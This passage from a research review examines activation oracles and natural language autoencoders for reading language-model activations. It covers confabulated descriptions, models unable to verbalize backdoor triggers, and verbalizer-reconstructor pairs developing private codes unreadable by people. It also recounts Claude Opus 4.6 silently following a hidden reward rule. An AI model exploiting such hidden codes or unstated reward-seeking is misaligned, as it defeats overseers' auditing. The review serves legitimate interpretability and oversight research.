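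Bauer and colleagues think this largely explains why Jakkli and colleagues found oracles close to useless for detecting sycophancy. It can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, which was about 0.6 at best. The two groups used different test cases, and the earlier set was small.

Oracles tend to favor whichever option comes last in a question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed. Averaging the two results removes the bias, but this works only for questions with a short list of possible answers.

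### Whether an oracle can tell when it is right

An auditor could tolerate frequent errors if the oracle gave some sign of them. Karvonen and colleagues concede that they never trained their oracle to express uncertainty and that it usually answers even when its confidence is low. Torrielli and colleagues looked for such a sign by running the Taboo test on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each method of estimating confidence.

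Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help identify correct answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked much better. Bauer and colleagues use agreement between samples to filter answers. On their version of Taboo, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left answers to only about a fifth of the questions.

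An oracle's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, an oracle that output "10" for every sum would be perfectly consistent. The filter works on Taboo because the wrong answers vary more than the right ones, but an auditor can't assume that this holds for a new question.

The largest improvement came from choosing the answer from a list of 20 possible words. In free text, the four oracles named the secret word between 22% and 43% of the time. When Torrielli and colleagues calculated the probability of each word on the list and took the highest, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. Most of the wrong free-text answers were words that weren't on the list, such as "secret" and "password", and were often copied from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word still had the highest probability among the 20. An activation can therefore affect an oracle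 in the right way even when the oracle writes the wrong word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws the same distinction in a study of oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

The oracles did best when a person supplied the right word and they only had to choose it. In free text, they often defaulted to a common word that fit the question. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use them to learn about unnamed concepts.

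### What the labels allow

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that all these methods are limited mainly by their source of correct answers. Researchers can train a verbalizer this way only on activations whose contents they can somehow determine, and the verbalizer then has to generalize from that narrow range to all other activations.

In the hubris example, the training answer describes o1-preview's instruction. Nobody checked, or could have checked, whether it matches Llama's activations. Suppose that when Llama was told to boast, its activations also encoded a further distinction between kinds of boasting that has no name in English. The training answer wouldn't mention that distinction, so a verbalizer that did would assign less probability to o1-preview's sentence and have a higher loss. Training therefore discourages such descriptions, at least for the questions it covers.

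The range of answers also depends on what o1-preview could generate. Pan and colleagues had to instruct it to stop using "nostalgia", "calmness" and "joy" when it produced emotional goals.

The loss also rewards guessing. When the activations don't contain the answer to a question, the verbalizer can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common for that kind of question. Bauer and colleagues suspect that many LatentQA questions can't be answered from the activations, which would explain the fish. They replaced the LatentQA questions with questions about the target's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the target's activations on that text. This change alone raised the oracle's score on their set of tests from 0.244 to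 0.310, where 0 is chance. With all their changes, the score reached 0.435. The correct answers now depend on what the target went on to write, which is closer to its own processing than an instruction written by o1-preview. But they still cover only what the target put into words and Sonnet asked about.

Context prediction requires no human or machine judgment, because the answer is always a piece of the document. But this trains the oracle in what Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion, which means reconstructing the nearby text from the activations. An oracle could do this perfectly and still be unable to describe a distinction that the text never spells out.

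SAE directions have a possible advantage as a source of training data, because nobody chooses them in advance. Karvonen and colleagues added automatically written descriptions of these directions to the training mix, with mixed results. They kept a description only if it accurately predicted which texts activated the direction. This removed about a quarter of the 20,000 directions they examined in each SAE. The filter was sensible, since bad descriptions would have trained the oracle to give wrong answers, but it would also have removed any direction that stood for something ordinary descriptions can't capture.

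Having to ask a question is a separate limitation, because the question can assume part of the answer. "What is the secret word in this text?" assumes that there is a secret and that it is a word. Karvonen and colleagues avoided such hints in one experiment. They fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and gave the oracle the difference with a general request to describe the text. An AI agent then used the oracle's answers to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. It scored about 2 out of 5, which means that it identified the general topic, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Most of these models behaved normally outside their topic, so a higher score may not have been possible. This approach can find a topic that the questioner hadn't thought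 of, as long as the topic is familiar.

These oracles went beyond their labels in some respects. They worked on models that had changed since the oracles were trained, named secret words and favorite foods that they couldn't have recalled, and had some success describing differences between activations, which they had never seen in training. In each case, they described an unfamiliar vector in words they already knew. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks with clear labels, the oracles matched simple probes but never clearly beat them, so answering in language didn't seem to extract more information than a probe did.

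An oracle might combine familiar words to describe a distinction that nobody has named, just as "the blue of a clear sky but not of a sailor's uniform" can explain *goluboy* to someone who has never heard the word. To test this, researchers could take a direction that the target uses and that no existing label fits, have the oracle describe it, and give the description to people who haven't seen the activations. If those people could then sort new texts the way the target does, and do it better than with any existing label, the description would contain information that the oracle's training answers didn't. None of the oracle tests above did this.

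## Training descriptions by rebuilding the activation from the text

An oracle needs correct answers to train on, and nobody has them for most activations. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that scores a description without anyone needing to know what the activation means. One model describes the activation in text, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores. The two models form a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code; in an NLA, the code is a few paragraphs of English.

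The method works on any activation, so researchers don't have to choose a property or write a question first. In principle, this makes an NLA better suited than an oracle to describing a concept nobody thought to ask about, but it is less clear whether the training encourages such descriptions.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

In the example of the couplet about the hungry rabbit, the target model, Claude Opus 4.6, has read the first line, about the carrot, and the researchers save its activation $h$ at the line break that follows. The verbalizer starts as a full copy of Opus 4.6. The researchers prompt it to write four or five short snippets describing a vector, and they replace the embedding of one placeholder token in the prompt with $h$. The verbalizer then writes a text $z$. For this activation, $z$ described humorous verse that would probably end with a rabbit, although Opus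 4.6 hadn't yet written the second line.

The vector's length matters here, as it did in Patchscopes. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every vector to the same length, well above that of a typical embedding. They suspect that this helps the vector reach the layers that can use it.

The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ inside a short fixed prompt, and the researchers take its activation $u$ at the last token. This isn't yet an estimate of $h$, because $u$ comes from a model that has just read a description of some verse, while $h$ comes from a model that has just read the verse. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the two vectors lie in different regions of the same space. An affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and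 adds a constant vector, carries one region into the other:

$$\hat{h} = AR(z) = W u + b$$

The reconstructor learns $W$ and $b$ during training, along with its other weights.

Each NLA covers a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the target model, and can miss information that is easier to find in other layers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested them on models with a secret Taboo word. For six of the words, the verbalizer named the word more reliably when given an activation from an early layer, even though it had never trained on one.

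### How the two halves learn

Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original vectors and the rebuilt ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The outer average is over activations from a large body of text, and the inner average is over the descriptions that the verbalizer $AV$ might write for each activation. The researchers scale all activations to length 1 beforehand, so only their direction matters.

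The researchers train the reconstructor by regression, the standard way to fit a network to known answers. The correct output for each description is the activation $h$ that the verbalizer described, so they can calculate how to change each weight to bring the reconstructor's output $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$.

The same calculation doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output is a sequence of words. A small change to its weights changes the probability that it writes "rabbit", but any given text either contains the word or doesn't. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning, which tries several outputs and makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose it writes three descriptions of the carrot activation, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Training raises the probability of the description with the error of 0.2 and lowers the probability of the one with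 0.6, without identifying which words reduced the error. Bazzani and Mossing ran 500 such steps, each with eight descriptions for each of 256 activations.

Training updates both the verbalizer and the reconstructor at every step. The reconstructor learns to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's current text, while the verbalizer learns to write text that the current reconstructor can use. The loss doesn't require the text to be understandable to a person.

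### What the fraction of variance explained measures

A squared error means little until it is compared with something. The usual baseline is to guess the average activation $\bar{h}$ every time, which takes no information about the particular activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Imagine a target whose activations have two entries, and a test set of only two activations. Their average is (0.6, 0).

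| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error of guessing (0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64, or 0.625. Some researchers instead report cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For rescaled vectors, the squared error is 2 × (1 − cosine), as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. The cosines in the table are 0.96 and 0.80, with an average of 0.88. This average is much higher than the FVE partly because both activations have 0.6 as their first entry, which raises the cosine similarity but not the FVE.

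FVE weights each distinction by how far it moves the activation vector, as does training. An FVE of 0.625 therefore doesn't mean that the text conveys 62.5% of the concepts in an activation. Suppose the activations had a third entry, equal to 0.1 when the model represents the user as joking and −0.1 when it doesn't. A description that never mentioned joking would lower the FVE by only about 0.015, however much the distinction affected the model's replies.

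FVE is also a poor guide to which of two NLAs is more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for three Claude models and checked whether the descriptions recovered facts the researchers could work out independently. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The three models differ in many ways, so the researchers conclude little from the comparison.

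### Why the training needs a warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first initialized both halves as plain copies of the target. The verbalizer had never been given a late-layer activation in place of an embedding, so it wrote nonsense, and training was unstable. If all the descriptions are about equally useless, their scores give the verbalizer little to learn from.

They solved this by giving both halves some supervised training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, saved the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to the cut. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

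Claude never received the activations. Its prompt asked it to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and the researchers admit that this wording is leading. One text, about Korean history, broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary included the formal style, an upcoming account of a cabinet meeting, and the need to finish the word "Joseon". These are sensible guesses about what a model might represent at that point, and a careful human reader would notice the same things.

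After this warm start, FVE is usually around 0.3 to 0.4. Training then continues with reinforcement learning, without further summaries, and each doubling of the number of steps raises FVE by roughly the same amount. The NLAs for the three Claude models ended with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. An NLA for Gemma-3-27B went from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

During this stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also penalize the verbalizer for moving away from the way it wrote after the warm start. It is trained to maximize

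$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(AV \,\Vert\, AV_{\text{init}}\right)$$

Here $AV_{\text{init}}$ is the verbalizer after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A possible next token whose probability changes from $q$ to $p$ contributes $p \log(p/q)$. Raising an ordinary word from 10% to 20% contributes about 0.14. Raising a fragment of gibberish from one in a million to 50% contributes about 6.6, nearly fifty times as much.

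The penalty preserves fluency, but writing quality still fell steadily during training. The short paragraphs with topic headings that Claude had used in its summaries remained to the end.

### What this training does with an unfamiliar concept

NLA training has an advantage over oracle training because, after the warm start, the verbalizer doesn't have to match a written answer. If Llama's activations encode a kind of boasting that has no name in English, and the verbalizer happens to describe it in a way that helps the reconstructor, that description scores better and training makes it more likely.

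But the verbalizer has to happen upon that description first, because reinforcement learning can only reward texts that the verbalizer writes. After the warm start, it writes like Claude's summaries, which describe things Claude could identify in the text and put into ordinary words. It could write a long phrase made of familiar words, such as "boasting about failures as if they were victories", and the reconstructor could use that phrase immediately, without learning any new words.

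It is much harder for the verbalizer to learn to use an invented word. The reconstructor can't use a new word until it has trained on many examples that pair the word with the same kind of activation. Until then, the word doesn't improve the score, so training doesn't reinforce it. The penalty also discourages new words, because even an apt one is as improbable under $AV_{\text{init}}$ as gibberish. A large enough gain in reconstruction could outweigh both obstacles, but using existing language is always easier.

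Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs on vectors that no text had produced. They built these from word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", for example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". They gave about 30,000 such combinations to the released NLAs for four open models. A single description contained the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizers can therefore interpret combinations that were not in their training data. But the expected answer was always an English word, so the experiment did not test concepts that have no name.

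### Garbled text and private codes

In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while FVE kept rising. The verbalizer and the reconstructor had learned a code that people couldn't read.

A code can transmit a vector without expressing any ideas, so garbled text need not be a sign that the activations contain ideas that English is poorly suited to express. A model like Llama-3.1-8B chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so each token can carry roughly 17 bits of information. Five hundred tokens could hold about 8,500 bits, enough for a crude two-bit version of each of the vector's 4,096 entries. The garbled text might therefore be closer to a list of coordinates than to a sentence in a foreign language.

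A readable text could also hide a code, for example in the order of its snippets or the choice between two synonyms. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished descriptions, gave the altered text to the reconstructor, and measured how far FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French each caused only a small drop, which didn't grow during training. If much of the information had been in the exact wording or order, these changes would have lowered FVE more.

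Condensing a description to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, had a larger effect. FVE fell substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. Both changes delete content, so some loss was inevitable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden code, but they think enough further training would probably produce one.

These tests would miss a code carried by the subject matter rather than the wording. Suppose the verbalizer learned to mention Korean kings whenever the target represented a certain kind of formality that has no name. A paraphrase or French translation would still mention Korean kings, so the reconstructor would recover the formality, but a human reader would think the activation had something to do with Korea. Such a code is plausible, because NLA descriptions do contain many false details that are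 loosely related to the text.

There is some informal evidence of such conventions. In a post for Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave an NLA's reconstructor labels for SAE directions. The labels had not been written by the NLA's verbalizer, and the vectors the reconstructor produced almost always matched the directions poorly. A reconstructor that worked equally well on anyone's English should have done better. However, Lin and Chanin suspect their test was flawed because an SAE direction is only one component of an activation, while the reconstructor learned to produce whole activations.

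### Chalnev's version

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* but got less readable results. Chalnev trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, again with a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. The supervised stage used LatentQA questions and nearby-token prediction instead of summaries, and the penalty kept the verbalizer close to the original Qwen model.

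Each description could be up to 128 tokens long, and the reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the scale used in the table above, that is a squared error of about 0.4. Converting this to an FVE requires knowing how much Qwen's activations vary.

Chalnev's verbalizer mostly guessed at the surrounding text. For a word problem in which Alice gives away apples, it described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev suspects that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the verbalizer was already doing, so if it starts by guessing the text, it will get better at guessing, and if it starts by writing descriptions, the reconstructor will learn to rely on them. If so, the style of an NLA's output reflects the warm start at least as much as the target.

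### Two ways to interpret an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8

These scores don't show that ordinary language is sufficient for most of what an activation contains. They also don't show that the text contains all the familiar content and that anything unfamiliar is in the 20% to 40% that the reconstructor failed to recover.

A text could let the reconstructor rebuild part of an activation without describing that part, contrary to what optimists assume. The target model computed the activation from its input text, and the reconstructor began as a copy of the layers that did so. Given that input text, the reconstructor could in principle reproduce the whole activation, including any concept that has no words.

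A reconstructor can recover much of an activation from a short piece of the input text. Bazzani and Mossing trained one that received only the last 12 tokens and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports a similar pattern in an open-model NLA that writes three paragraphs, the last of which is about the final token. Removing the first two paragraphs barely affected the reconstruction, while removing the last one damaged it far more.

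A text can therefore score well by prompting the reconstructor to perform much the same computation as the target. An untranslatable concept could be fully included in the "explained" 60% to 80%, because the right words would trigger it in the reconstructor, as the input did in the target, even though they wouldn't trigger it in a human reader.

NLA descriptions contain more than disguised quotations, however. Descriptions for the Claude models sometimes quote sentences from the input, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on passages longer than the 500 tokens available, so the verbalizer couldn't copy everything. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes giving the same prompt to three copies of a model, each with a different secret Taboo word, and applying a verbalizer trained only on the original model.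 The three sets of activations led to three different answers, and because the prompt was the same, the differences had to come from the activations.

### What the unexplained part could be

Information that fails to get through the text may still be expressible in words. After its warm start, the Gemma NLA left 62% of the variance unexplained. A day and a half later it left 29%, using the same vocabulary to describe the same layer, so text could carry more than half of what had been missing. FVE was still rising with the logarithm of training time when the researchers stopped, so the final figure partly reflects how long they trained.

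Some of the remaining variance is probably detail that nobody would bother to write down. The activation for a thousand-word passage contains traces of its names, word order and punctuation, but Claude's summaries were limited to 200 words. The reconstructor also introduces errors, because it may place something the description mentions in slightly the wrong direction. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so two descriptions of one activation will omit different things. Part of the variance may also represent nothing, if the target's computations have side effects that no later layer uses.

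Chalnev found that a description can omit information that is easy to put into words, such as the language of a text. In one test, another model had to identify the language from the verbalizer's description. It was right 50.7% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed, while a probe on the same activations was right 99.5% of the time. The verbalizer had trained only on English, and when Chalnev trained another version on several languages, the score rose to 78.5%.

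Arithmetic gave a similar result. For problems with two-digit answers, the description never contained the right answer and contained the right first digit about half the time. A probe recovered the first digit from the activation every time. In both cases, someone who already knew what to look for could find information that the verbalizer had left out.

Longer training doesn't always fix such omissions. Bazzani and Mossing tracked whether descriptions of Qwen's activations mentioned a plausible method for solving a math problem, and whether they indicated when a book was written. Both scores rose early in training and then declined, even as the reconstruction kept improving, so the descriptions lost some of the content that people would most like to read. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with other details that helped the reconstructor more.

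None of this rules out untranslatable content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", meaning the model can't express it in language. They mention backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other tools can detect it. But the trigger can be an ordinary phrase that anyone would understand once they saw it. Information the model can't express is therefore not always information people can't understand, but both would fall within the same 20% to 40%.

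To separate them, researchers would have to study the remainder, $h - \hat{h}$. They could replace the target's activation with the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, let the target continue, and look for changes in its behavior. Any change would be due to something in the remainder. If the target only got a name wrong, the missing content was familiar. A more interesting result would be a consistent change that people could predict from the remainder but couldn't explain to each other, even after studying many examples.

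## Whether a text that identifies an activation also describes it

An NLA's text can be wrong even about the part of an activation that the reconstructor recovers. The name "Jerusalem artichoke" is similarly misleading, since the vegetable isn't an artichoke and has no connection with Jerusalem, but a shopper who asks for one gets the right vegetable. Šekrst and Geld argue that an NLA's text can likewise identify an activation even if its claims about the activation are false, because the reconstructor only has to work out which activation the text refers to.

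### Identifying and characterizing

Suppose the verbalizer writes that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Šekrst and Geld call the first part an identifying clause, because it picks out the activation, and the second a characterizing clause, because it claims what the activation does. If the identifying clause is enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation, deleting the characterizing clause doesn't change the reconstruction. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not change the reconstruction either.

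A clause meant to describe the activation usually changes the reconstructed vector slightly. The score rises if the change brings the vector closer to the original, so a false clause with the right sort of vocabulary can raise it as much as a true one.

In the Dallas example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. The California swap directly tested the role of Texas in that process, but the reconstruction score does not.

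Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognize the problem, advise people to treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses, and support their own case studies with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best in the cases where people have the least need for an NLA. Researchers can often check a hypothesis about ordinary behavior, but they have no known answer to compare it with when they suspect a commercial model of hiding its goals.

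### Picking one activation out of a thousand

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Slava Chalnev generated a description of each of 1,000 activations, rebuilt a vector from each description and looked for the original activation closest to that vector. The closest activation was the correct one 95.7% of the time, and the correct one was among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Chalnev says this result mostly confirms that the training worked, not that the descriptions are good.

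The same verbalizer did worse than simple probes on all six classification tasks that Chalnev tried. When another model used a description to judge whether a short biography was about a man or a woman, it was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for a probe on the same activations. For classifying sentiment as positive or negative, the figures were 72.5% and 88.5%. A description could therefore identify one activation among a thousand without reliably conveying a simple fact about the text.

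A text can identify an activation even if it describes it partly wrongly. Activations from unrelated texts differ in many ways at once, so a loose and partly wrong summary is still closer to its own activation than to the others. Chalnev's verbalizer changed Alice's apples to Sarah's marbles, but few of the other 999 texts were probably about a girl giving away small objects.

A harder test compares the correct description with alternatives that differ from it in only one respect. Denamganaï (2026) ran such a test in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The reconstructor rebuilt a vector from each of two candidate descriptions, and the description whose vector was closer to the real activation won. The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another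 model falsify a single claim in each description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With 35 usable conversations, the 95% confidence interval ran from 47% to 73%.

Falsifying one claim increased the reconstruction error, measured as the angle between the vectors, by 0.06 degrees on average, while substituting another conversation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the falsehood did.

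However, Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, and other measurements suggest that most claims in this NLA's descriptions are false or unsupported. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth could not have chosen between those. The altered claims were also all about the conversation, so the test didn't measure how well the reconstructor would do with claims about the model's processing.

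### How much of a description is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the input text. Accuracy fell as claims became more specific. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the text supported 64% of claims about its themes, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

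Repetition helps somewhat in deciding which claims to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. In practice, they look for recurring themes in the descriptions and give little weight to a detail that appears once.

They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any individual claim. Šekrst and Geld think the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject of the text, and that true claims are the closest. They point out that a test of truth would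 have penalized related and unrelated false claims equally.

If true claims help reconstruction more, further training should favor them. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

In smaller open models, training seems to make the descriptions worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three of them and found that unsupported claims and badly written sentences both increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and judged 76% to 93% of the claims to be contradicted or unsupported by the source text. This measure is strict in that a correct claim that the carrot couplet would end with "rabbit" would presumably count as unsupported, because the word wasn't in the text yet.

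Many of the errors can't be excused this way. Given a line stating that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced the name Kristopher Ellis, then the last name Gellell, then the name Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look a little like "Grizzell", which may have helped the reconstructor.

These descriptions were still informative. Another model could pick the real continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time using only a released NLA's description. Much of the useful information must have come from themes, style and partly correct details.

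### Training on falsehoods

Zhang and Turner tested how false a text can be while still allowing an activation to be reconstructed from it. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. They warm-started one on Claude's summaries, as usual, and the other on summaries that they had told Claude to make false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

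| | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, though nearly everything it wrote was still false. The share of the ordinary NLA's claims that were true fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

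In another run, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary in the warm start. Reinforcement learning removed it from all the descriptions in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training quickly removes useless text like this, but it doesn't penalize a false claim that helps the reconstructor.

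False claims would be useful for two likely reasons. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything else up, and the last word seems to matter a lot. An NLA whose warm start included only the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood goes with. This would be a private code, like the imagined one in which Korean kings stood for a kind of formality.

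In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this sort in a toy setting. The short stories and marketplace scenes came from templates, so the correct value of every claim was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A reconstructor that hadn't trained with that verbalizer relied far less on the false wording in the same descriptions, but still relied on the true claims.

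It's less clear whether released NLAs use codes. Denamganaï had an outside model paraphrase descriptions from the Qwen NLA, and the typical paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward the one produced from another conversation's description. The NLA therefore doesn't depend much on its exact wording. But like the earlier paraphrasing tests, this one would miss a code carried by the subject matter.

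Dingeto also audited the Qwen NLA by changing 1,517 specific claims and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes had a clear effect. This is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction held up when Dingeto paraphrased the text and got much worse when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general gist.

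### Editing the description and steering the model

The best reply to the objection comes from experiments in which a change to the description changes what the target model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's description of the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and gave both versions to the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break:

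$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edit}}) - AR(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes most of what the two texts share, including invented details such as the white jacket, so the model mainly receives the difference between a rabbit and a mouse.

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Even with $\alpha$ in this range, fewer than 80% of the completions ended in one of those two words, and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%.

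They also tried replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This is a stricter test, because the text has to supply everything the model needs at that position. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. It consistently led Claude 3.5 Haiku to produce "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning, so the failure on Opus may have been due to the choice of layer.

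In the couplet experiment, the researchers put the word "mouse" into the description, so the vector might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a rule that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. NLA descriptions of the activations at the end of the rule did mention it, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and steered the model with the difference.

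Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector, even though nobody had added the word "odd" to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about what would earn a reward. But the rate of even answers depended on small details of the prompt, such as the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the basic behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

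Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits have real effects but draw a weaker conclusion from them. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The edits would then show that the activation affects the choice of number, but not whether it is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, since steering would have the same effect in all three cases.

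Steering successfully with a phrase also doesn't show that the phrase was true of the original activation. The white jacket was invented, but if someone changed "white jacket" to "black jacket" and steered with the difference, Opus might well become more likely to mention black clothing. This would show that the reconstructor can turn words into effective directions, a useful ability, but not that the original activation represented a white jacket. The case for "rabbit" is stronger because of the earlier suppression experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which didn't involve an NLA.

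Šekrst and Geld propose routinely checking characterizing clauses by editing them. If changing a clause leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score doesn't support the clause, and readers should treat it as unverified. If the reconstruction moves, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the clause implies. They haven't tried this, and the jacket example suggests it would need a further control. Removing a direction should matter more when the model was using it, so removing "rabbit" should change the couplet and removing "white jacket" should not.

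### Rewarding partial information

Another response is to change the training. Lek and colleagues argue that the usual score doesn't reward some of the true information a description can provide. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, each with length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor has to output a single vector. If it outputs "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. With no description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The word "horizontal" therefore doesn't improve the score, even though it is true and informative.

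Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the description:

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

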